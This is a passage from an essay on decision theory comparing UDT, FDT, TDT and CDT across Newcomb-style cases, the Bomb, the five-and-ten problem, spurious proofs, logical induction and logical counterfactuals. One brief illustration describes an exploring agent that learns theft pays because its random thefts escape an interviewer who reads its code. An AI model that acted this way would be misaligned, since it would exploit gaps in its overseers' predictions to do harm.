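Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) has the agent choose a whole policy, which covers everything she might observe. She evaluates each policy by the beliefs she had before she observed anything, selects the best, and then looks up what it prescribes for what she has seen. In the notation used earlier for TDT, the two theories maximise different sums:

| Theory | What the agent maximises |
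|---|---|
| TDT, if she updates | Σ *u(x)* · P(*x* given what she has seen and do(output = *a*)) |
| UDT | Σ *u(x)* · P(*x* given do(policy = *π*)) |

In counterfactual mugging, a UDT agent compares the expected value of paying, $4,950, with that of refusing, $0, and adopts the policy of paying. When the coin lands tails, she pays. She knows she has lost, but she uses that knowledge only to determine which action her policy prescribes.

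An agent who chooses policies can always copy one who updates, by adopting the policy of doing what seems best after each observation, but the reverse isn't always possible. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that whenever the two methods differ, choosing policies gives better results. That is true when one measures results by their average before the observation, but someone who has just lost $100 will dispute that measure.

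Philosophers had suggested similar theories before. David Gauthier proposed that a person should carry out a plan if it was the best one to adopt at some earlier time, but he didn't say which time. Edward McClennen required that she had actually resolved to follow the plan, so his theory can't help someone who gets no warning. Under Christopher Meacham's 2010 theory, an agent follows the strategy she would have chosen from her initial beliefs, before she had any evidence. Greene sees a problem if Meacham's agent evaluates strategies by their causal effects. With no evidence, she doesn't know whether the Predictor has already made its forecast. A one-boxing strategy helps only if it hasn't, so to choose that strategy she must give this possibility a probability of at least 0.1%. It is hard to say what probability someone without any evidence should give.

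UDT avoids this difficulty by combining the choice of policies with TDT's idea that the agent fixes the output of a computation wherever it occurs. Soares and Fallenstein show why UDT needs both. In the first blackmail case, a causal agent that chose policies would refuse to pay after the researcher deployed her virus. The agent would still pay in retro blackmail, because it would treat the researcher's calculation from the old code as independent of itself. Barnett nevertheless proposes a policy-based theory that keeps causal dependence and accounts for predictors and simulations in another way. Under this theory, as under UDT, the agent disregards some of what it has observed. Barnett considers this a virtue when the agent needs to give other people reliable assurances.

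FDT's formula also replaces the act with the output of a decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted by Greene, write that FDT agents "simply act as they would have ideally pre-committed to act". To do this in counterfactual mugging, an FDT agent has to choose her function's whole policy and ignore the result of the toss, as a UDT agent does.

### When both boxes are transparent

Gibbard and Harper also described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player sees what is in the opaque box before she decides whether to take the $1,000. They imagined a million players, of whom 10,000 found a million dollars. All but 100 of those then left the $1,000 on the table, saying that otherwise they wouldn't be millionaires. Gibbard and Harper thought this absurd. CDT recommends taking the $1,000, and so does EDT once the player can see what is in the box.

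The answer changes when she chooses a policy. Suppose the Predictor fills the box if it foresees that she would leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box, and suppose it is right 99% of the time. She has four possible policies:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| leave the $1,000 | take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| leave the $1,000 | leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
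| take the $1,000 | take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| take the $1,000 | leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 if she sees the million and take it if she doesn't. UDT and FDT both recommend this. The policy costs her $1,000 whenever she finds a full box, but it is the reason she almost always finds one. The hitchhiker's problem has the same structure, because a man who has reached home can see that the driver rescued him.

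Yudkowsky argues in the TDT paper that any reflectively consistent theory must recommend leaving the $1,000. He objects to Gibbard and Harper's appeal to absurdity because they judge a new theory by how its advice feels to someone who holds an old one. He imagines a woman, Abby, whose brain has a fault that makes her always pick the first option in alphabetical order when she has exactly four. Any other choice then feels absurd to her, but she can still discover the fault by comparing how people who use different methods of choosing fare.

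But TDT's rule doesn't clearly give the answer he wants. If the player holds fixed everything she has seen, including the million, taking the $1,000 as well gets her $1,000 more. If she lets the contents of the box vary with her output, she has to suppose that a box she can see is full would be empty if she took both. Schwarz also rejects the policy-based answer. He thinks taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, even though most people who do it leave with only $1,000.

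### The Bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which an agent can suffer more for following a policy. She must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, which she can see, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent to predict her choice. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulated agent took Right, and kept Left empty if the simulated agent took Left. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note explaining that she had predicted Right.

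FDT recommends Left because an agent who would take Left even on seeing the bomb will almost never see one, and she saves $100. By this calculation, the policy of taking Right is better only if she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. But she can see the bomb, and paying $100 would save her life. MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation therefore violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the one with the best result.

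This is an objection to UDT and FDT. An agent who updates on the bomb takes Right, so it doesn't apply to TDT on the reading that makes her refuse Omega. The price of that reading is the loss of the answers that Yudkowsky wanted in the transparent cases:

| | CDT | EDT | TDT, if she updates on what she sees | UDT and policy-choosing FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | both boxes | one box | one box | one box |
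| Transparent boxes, million visible | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Virus already deployed | pay | pay | pay | refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | refuse | refuse | refuse | pay |
| Bomb visible in Left | Right | Right | Right | Left |

The last entry in the right-hand column depends on what the simulated agent saw, which MacAskill's story leaves open. Suppose it saw no bomb in the left box. The best policy is then to take Left if there is no bomb and Right if there is one. The predictor will foresee Left and leave the box empty, and in the rare case where she errs, the agent sees the bomb and pays $100 to take Right. UDT and FDT therefore recommend Right in this version, and they recommend Left only if the simulated agent also saw the bomb and the note.

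In that version, a defender can add that the agent should consider that she may be in the simulation. Someone who would take Left sees a bomb every time a predictor simulates her, but only once in a trillion trillion times in real life. If she can't tell the difference, she is almost certainly in the simulation, where taking Left burns nobody. However, this reply changes the case, because MacAskill stipulates that taking Left *will* kill her.

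*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts MacAskill's description but denies that it counts against the theory. People who would take Left keep their lives and their $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. The post quotes a commenter, Vaniver, who compares MacAskill's argument to judging a decision to fly only by the passengers whose plane crashed.

The comparison is a fair defence of being someone who takes Left, and MacAskill can accept that. But he asks what to do once the bomb is in view, and a passenger who was right to board the plane would still use a parachute if she found one on the way down. Defenders of FDT can reply that using a parachute doesn't make planes more likely to crash, whereas being someone who takes Right makes it almost certain that the bomb will be there.

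## Supposing that a fixed computation gave a different answer

In the Bomb case, an agent who follows FDT compares what would happen if her decision function returned "Left" with what would happen if it returned "Right". But the function is fixed, so it has only one output for her situation, and the other is as impossible as 678 × 987 equalling 669,168. A *logical counterfactual* is the supposition that a fixed computation returned an output other than its actual one.

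Nothing in Savage's model determines the agent's act, so she never has to suppose that a fixed computation gave a different answer. The difficulty arises when the model contains the agent and so determines her act. Soares and Fallenstein discuss this problem at length.

### Worlds not yet known to be impossible

Yudkowsky defends TDT's use of impossible suppositions by arguing that a deliberating agent doesn't yet know which ones are impossible. He illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, mathematicians could reason coherently about what would follow if it were false. Someone who knows the proof can derive a contradiction from the same supposition, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

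On this view, the causal agent who imagines one computation giving two answers is like a mathematician after the proof, while the TDT agent is like one before it. The TDT agent may have a good guess about what she will do, but Yudkowsky doesn't count this as knowledge if there is the slightest chance that more thought would change her answer. He still finds her position odd, calling it a "strange singularity" that he thinks contains nearly all the confusion about problems like Newcomb's.

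An agent that knows its own code may work out what it will do before it decides. Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so the agent can't be uncertain about its act. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, such an agent can't use conditioning to evaluate acts it is certain not to perform, because the conditional probabilities are 0/0.

### An agent that proves it should take $5

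An agent can go wrong even if it reasons by proof and never divides by zero. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent that wants only money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent as a program A and its world as a program U, and each program can refer to the other's code.

The agent A follows three instructions:

1. Search for a long time for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns 5, then U returns *x*, and if A returns 10, then U returns *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10.
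2. If the search finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

The world U is simpler. It returns 10 if A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5.

One would expect the search to find no reason to prefer the $5, so that A takes the $10 by default. But if the search is long enough, A takes the $5. The culprit is this statement:

P: "if A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0"

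P looks false, since U pays $10 to an agent that takes the $10. In formal logic, however, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If A doesn't return 10, every statement that begins "if A returns 10" is true, whatever comes next. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. A finds it, and since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
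3. U therefore returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A doesn't return 10, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The proof system can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, so it proves this "if" statement.
6. By Löb's theorem, which two FairBots rely on to cooperate, the system can therefore prove P.
7. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. A concludes that the $10 would be worth nothing, which is true only because A never takes it. Thinking longer doesn't help, because no step in the proof is mistaken.

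The code above treats the two bills differently, since a proof can lead it only to the $5. A program that treats them alike could search for any proof about what both acts pay, shortest first, and take the better act according to the first one it finds. This program takes the $10, because the true payoffs have a short proof from U's code. But suppose we replace U with a world that pays the same amounts after a long calculation. The proof of the true payoffs now has to follow that calculation, while the spurious proof can bypass it and hardly gets any longer, so the program finds the spurious proof first.

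### Doing what one has proved one won't do

In one repair, before the agent compares payoffs, it searches for a proof that it will *not* perform some act. If it finds one, it performs that act immediately.

The purpose of this perverse-sounding rule is to ensure that no such proof exists. Suppose P had a proof. U's code guarantees that if A returns 10, U returns 10. Together with P, this implies that if A returned 10, U would return both 0 and 10. The system could therefore prove that A doesn't return 10. The rule would then make A return 10, and the system would have proved something false about a finite calculation. A consistent system can't do this, so P has no proof, as long as the first search is long enough to find any proof of this sort. The argument from Löb's theorem now fails at step 2, because a proof of P no longer guarantees that A returns 5.

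Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that gets similar protection without a separate rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the policies in turn and returns the first one that provably leads to it. In the version of retro blackmail where the agent can't rewrite itself, the outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. The algorithm starts with losing nothing. It finds no proof that paying leads to this outcome, because the researcher would foresee the payment and deploy her virus. It does find a proof for refusing, so it refuses.

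If this algorithm could prove that it would not adopt some policy, it could also prove that the policy led to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false supposition. It would then adopt the policy and contradict the proof. So if arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, and the algorithm picks the policy with the best outcome it can prove.

The protection disappears when the algorithm advises a different program. Suppose that the choices High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and that the program always returns Low. The algorithm can prove that the program won't return Med, so it can prove that returning Med would pay 3. If it checks Med before High, it names Med as the best choice. It can't refute the proof by acting differently, because the program isn't its own. Soares and Fallenstein ask what it means for such a program to "choose" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written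 on it would count as an agent.

The algorithm also needs a device that can always tell whether a proof exists, which no computer can do. Its designers accept this because they want to define the best policy, not build a practical program. More seriously, many choices have no provable outcome, either because chance is involved or because other agents are searching for proofs about the algorithm. An agent needs probabilities to make these choices.

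### Probabilities for one's own output

Adding a little uncertainty doesn't remove the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find a spurious proof about what happens if it does. The agent could instead allow for a hardware fault that makes it take the other bill. But as the earlier cosmic ray case showed, what happens when its circuits fail is a poor guide to what the other bill is worth.

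A more ambitious approach is *logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and several colleagues published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true, and it keeps revising these prices. The main condition is that no trader whose strategy a computer can calculate efficiently may make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept failing to reflect a pattern that a simple program could detect, the program could profit from the mispricing forever. The condition therefore forces the prices to reflect such patterns, often long before a proof is available. Logical induction gives a principled account of how someone like Olga might arrive at a probability for the output of Andy's computation.

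However, an agent that conditions on its acts needs the *ratio* of two such probabilities, and the ratio can be badly wrong when both are tiny. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.01% chance that it will take the $10. It divides this into 0.001% for taking the bill and receiving $10, and 0.009% for taking it and receiving nothing. The $10 bill then seems to be worth

(0.001 / 0.01) × $10 = $1

so the agent takes the $5. Its probabilities are off by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and it never takes the other bill and finds out. Better reasoning about U's code will shrink the 0.009%, but the agent's chance of taking the $10 can shrink just as fast, which leaves the ratio wrong.

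To prevent this, we can use *epsilon-exploration*, which makes the agent take each act with some small probability ε. If the agent explores once in every hundred games, it soon sees that the $10 bill is worth $10. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent mustn't be able to predict when it is about to explore, or it could treat those games as a separate case and learn nothing from them about the others. They suggest that an agent should take a different act if it becomes too sure which act it will take, which is a probabilistic version of the rule about proofs.

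Exploration shows what happens when an agent does something *unpredictably*, which can differ from what happens when it does the same thing predictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants someone who won't steal. A theft that comes from a rare random step may go unforeseen and unpunished, so the agent learns that stealing is profitable, even though an agent that regularly steals wouldn't get the job.

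An agent that learns by exploring can go wrong in the same way in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the Predictor foresees the agent's normal choice but not its random exploratory ones, and the agent normally takes one box. Whenever it explores by taking both, it finds the opaque box full and gets $1,001,000. It learns to take both, and the Predictor begins to leave the opaque box empty. When the agent now explores by taking only that box, it gets nothing, so it keeps taking both for $1,000 a game, as a causal agent would.

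People rarely have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may find it strange to imagine taking the $5, and may even think, "I'd have to be blind," but she still sees that she would get only $5. Demski and Garrabrant think the right answer is easy to see because we look at the problem from outside. When we ask how a different agent would do in the same problem, we have already divided the universe into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent". An agent inside the problem can't observe where that hole is. They consider the possibility that no counterfactuals are correct and that agents invent them, but reply that this would not explain how intelligent agents manage to choose the larger bill.

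### Which other facts change with the output

A TDT agent avoids spurious proofs by using a causal graph. She only follows the arrows from her output, so she doesn't have to accept everything that follows logically from a false statement. But this works only if the graph already contains the right arrows, and a missing arrow can reverse the theory's recommendation.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent does whatever the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite 20% of the time. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. With an arrow from the agent's computation to the opponent's move, the expected scores are

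- cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

so the agent should cooperate. Without the arrow, the opponent has some fixed chance *p* of cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 2*p* and defection 2*p* + 1, so the agent should defect.

Someone who knows how the opponent works can draw the arrow by hand. An agent that models the world as molecules would have to find the opponent's program among them and recognise its own computation in that program, which might be written in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code. It would also have to judge how its output bears on programs that don't refer to it, such as those of other agents who know only roughly how it behaves. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein knew of no general method for doing this. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says that Yudkowsky and Soares still listed an account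 of their counterfactuals as an open problem in the FDT paper, and he concludes that FDT is more a "promissory note" than a theory.

Arithmetic shows why a general method is hard to find. Suppose that 678 × 987 were 669,168 instead of 669,186. The true value of 678 × 988 is 669,864. If we keep this second product fixed, adding one more 678 adds 696. If we lower it to 669,846, we have to change the next product too, and so on without end. Arithmetic has no rule for where to stop. MacAskill argues that if a simple sum such as 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336 were false, mathematics would be so different that the laws of physics would fail, and the world would contain no atoms and nothing of value. A defender can reply that people who use the calculator graph don't imagine anything like this. They change one node and what depends on it, and leave physics alone. This is a fair description of what people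 do, but it doesn't explain why they are right to do it.

Proof-based UDT doesn't need anyone to draw arrows, because it treats the whole environment as a program and searches for proofs about it, but it can miss connections that matter. In a game by Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9 and expects it to predict this. The agent simulates him, sees the 9 and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor does worse. The agent takes the 9 as given, although the human wrote it only because of what he believed about agents like this one. To say whether he would have written a different number if UDT gave different advice, we again need to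 know which facts depend on an output.

### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper, devotes much of *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) to these suppositions. He begins with a player who can see that the million-dollar box is empty. If someone asks what she would get by taking only that box, the natural answer in ordinary English is "nothing", but Yudkowsky and Soares often write as if it were "a million dollars". He advises them to stop making claims about what would happen if she performed the act, and instead to evaluate each act by supposing that FDT outputs it. A defender can accept this with little change, since TDT's 2009 formula already supposes an output rather than an act.

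His next objection is more serious. Mathematicians often refute a claim, such as that there is a largest prime number, by supposing it is true and accepting whatever follows, including contradictions. If logical counterfactuals work the same way, supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing lets us conclude that the opaque box is empty, but also that it holds a million dollars and a round square. The five-and-ten agent went wrong because of the same feature of logic. Following the arrows in a graph avoids this problem, but only if we already know which arrows the graph should have.

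Schwarz also doubts that an agent's probabilities remain coherent under such a supposition. The agent is certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposed output is false, yet she has to treat it as true. But anyone who gives 669,168 an even chance of being the product of 678 and 987 is incoherent in much the same way, and no limited reasoner can avoid this kind of incoherence. The objection does count against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim in the FDT paper that they could easily adapt a theorem of Joyce's. That theorem derives the maximising of expected utility from more basic rules about preference, and Schwarz points out that it assumes coherent probabilities.

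He also asks which of the theory's other outputs stay fixed. Suppose FDT in fact recommends one act in one problem and another in a second. If changing the first recommendation also changes the second, the theory may recommend an act in one problem only because of the benefits of a different act in the other.

Schwarz wonders why the supposition has to be impossible. An agent could suppose, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." Such agents are possible, even if they don't follow FDT. This would work well for a Predictor that has examined her, since it would have made a different forecast if she had been a different kind of agent. It works less well for two programs that carry out the same computation but have never been in contact, like Altair's Mayan and Chinese devices. If one of them had been a different kind of agent, the other would presumably not have changed. Schwarz's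 alternative therefore gives up part of what Yudkowsky wanted, the link between every run of a computation.

In a case he calls *Procreation*, the link between runs leads to an unwelcome result. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended remaining childless, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having children. Suppose he values a childless life at 100, a life with children at 20 and never existing at 0. If *r* is the chance that his father's choice depended on the same output, having children is worth 20 and remaining childless is worth 100(1 − *r*), so FDT recommends having children if *r* is above 80%.

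A defender can reply that men whose decision function returns "remain childless" are mostly never born, so those who have children do better on average. This repeats the earlier dispute about policies. An agent who updates on the fact that he exists remains childless, so the case is a problem for UDT and FDT. It is not a problem for TDT on the reading where TDT refuses Omega's request for $100.

Finally, Schwarz suggests getting the benefits of cooperation by changing what agents want, without any unusual counterfactuals. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones each get 1 year in prison if both stay silent and 5 years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. Suppose each clone cares equally about both sentences. If her clone stays silent, the total is 2 years if she stays silent too and 10 if she confesses. If her clone confesses, the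 total is 10 years either way. Staying silent is therefore never worse, so CDT allows it. Similarly, a proud man who would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer makes a poor target. Schwarz grants that such agents still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks cases like that practically never arise.

### When two processes run the same computation

Even if we knew how to suppose a different output, we would have to find every place where the computation occurs. MacAskill argues that physics may not determine this. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign whenever the first doesn't, and vice versa:

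| | 2 + 3 | 2 − 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calculator | 5 | −1 |
| Foreign calculator | −5 | 1 |

If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If people in the foreign country use the sign to mark *positive* numbers, both calculators run the same algorithm and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks no further fact about the machines could settle which description is right. If he is right, whether a Predictor's simulation runs the player's algorithm also depends on how we interpret its symbols. FDT would recommend taking one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another.

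The calculators are a weak example. Whatever we call their algorithms, anyone who sees 5 on the ordinary display can infer −5 on the foreign one. A computation node for the sum can have arrows to both displays, with a function that reverses the sign on the second, much as the Neptunian calculator's function swaps the last two digits. Likewise, a Predictor's simulation can use any symbol for "one box", because the player needs to know only how the contents of the box depend on the result.

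MacAskill's wider point is harder to answer. On most accounts, a physical process carries out a computation if we can match its states to the computation's steps, and with enough ingenuity we can match almost any process to any computation. Some part of the US economy might correspond to FDT's algorithm under a strange enough scheme. Supposing that the algorithm gave a different output would then also mean supposing a different economy, even though the economy should have nothing to do with the choice between boxes.

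One possible reply is that Yudkowsky introduced computation nodes to represent uncertainty that remains after someone has inspected the machines. Suppose an observer has examined both the player and the economy. If the matching scheme works only because someone wrote it after learning the player's choice, the observer can't use the economy to predict that choice, so she has no reason to give the two a common node. The calculators pass this test, because either display helps to predict the other.

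This makes sameness depend partly on what the reasoner can recognise. An agent that fails to notice that its opponent runs a scrambled copy of its own code will treat the opponent's move as independent of its own, and may defect. That is a problem for a theory that was supposed to track a fact about computations, though every decision theory gives bad advice to agents with bad models. The test also shows only that one output is evidence about the other. TDT needs something stronger to decide which outputs would have changed together.

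### Determinism and causal counterfactuals

Defenders of TDT sometimes answer that CDT has to imagine impossible things too. If the laws of nature are deterministic, then together with the initial state of the universe they imply everything an agent does. Schwarz, in a post about a 2023 paper by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, sets out two claims that both seem true: if you had chosen differently, you would not have broken a law of nature, and the initial state of the universe would have been the same. Yet no possible world with the same laws and the same initial state contains a different choice. Many philosophers think giving up either claim causes trouble for CDT. Gallow argues that a theory based on interventions can keep both, but Schwarz isn't convinced.

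Another of Schwarz's puzzles shows why this matters for decisions. You have strong evidence that L is the true, deterministic system of laws and that P is the exact initial state of the universe. You must either affirm or deny "L and P", and you want to speak truly. Clearly, you should affirm it. But L and P together imply either that you will affirm or that you won't, and if you did the opposite of what they imply, "L and P" would have been false. If L and P are in fact true, the results are these:

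| What L and P imply | If you affirm | If you deny |
|---|---|---|
| You affirm | you speak truly | you speak truly, because "L and P" would have been false |
| You deny | you speak falsely, because "L and P" would have been false | you speak falsely |

In each row, both answers do equally well. But there is a small chance that the evidence is misleading and "L and P" is false, in which case it is better to deny it. So an agent who reasons this way denies something she has excellent reason to believe.

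She can get the sensible answer by holding L and P fixed, on the grounds that her choice can't cause either of them. But in the first row, she then has to imagine that she denies even though the laws and the past guarantee that she affirms. This is the same kind of contradiction that followers of FDT have to entertain.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* rejects the comparison. It argues that CDT doesn't require an agent to hold the initial conditions fixed, so she never has to imagine performing one act while they determine another. This removes the contradiction. But the agent can't cause the initial conditions, so a causal theorist who accepts this argument can no longer say simply that CDT holds fixed whatever the act can't cause. The theorist needs a rule for which parts of the past may vary, one that lets the early universe change but keeps the prediction in Newcomb's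 problem fixed.

Causal theorists still have an advantage, because a universe with a slightly different past or slightly different laws is logically possible, and they can argue about which of these worlds to consider. Defenders of TDT and FDT can't settle their question by choosing among possible worlds, because a function gives the same output for the same input in all of them.
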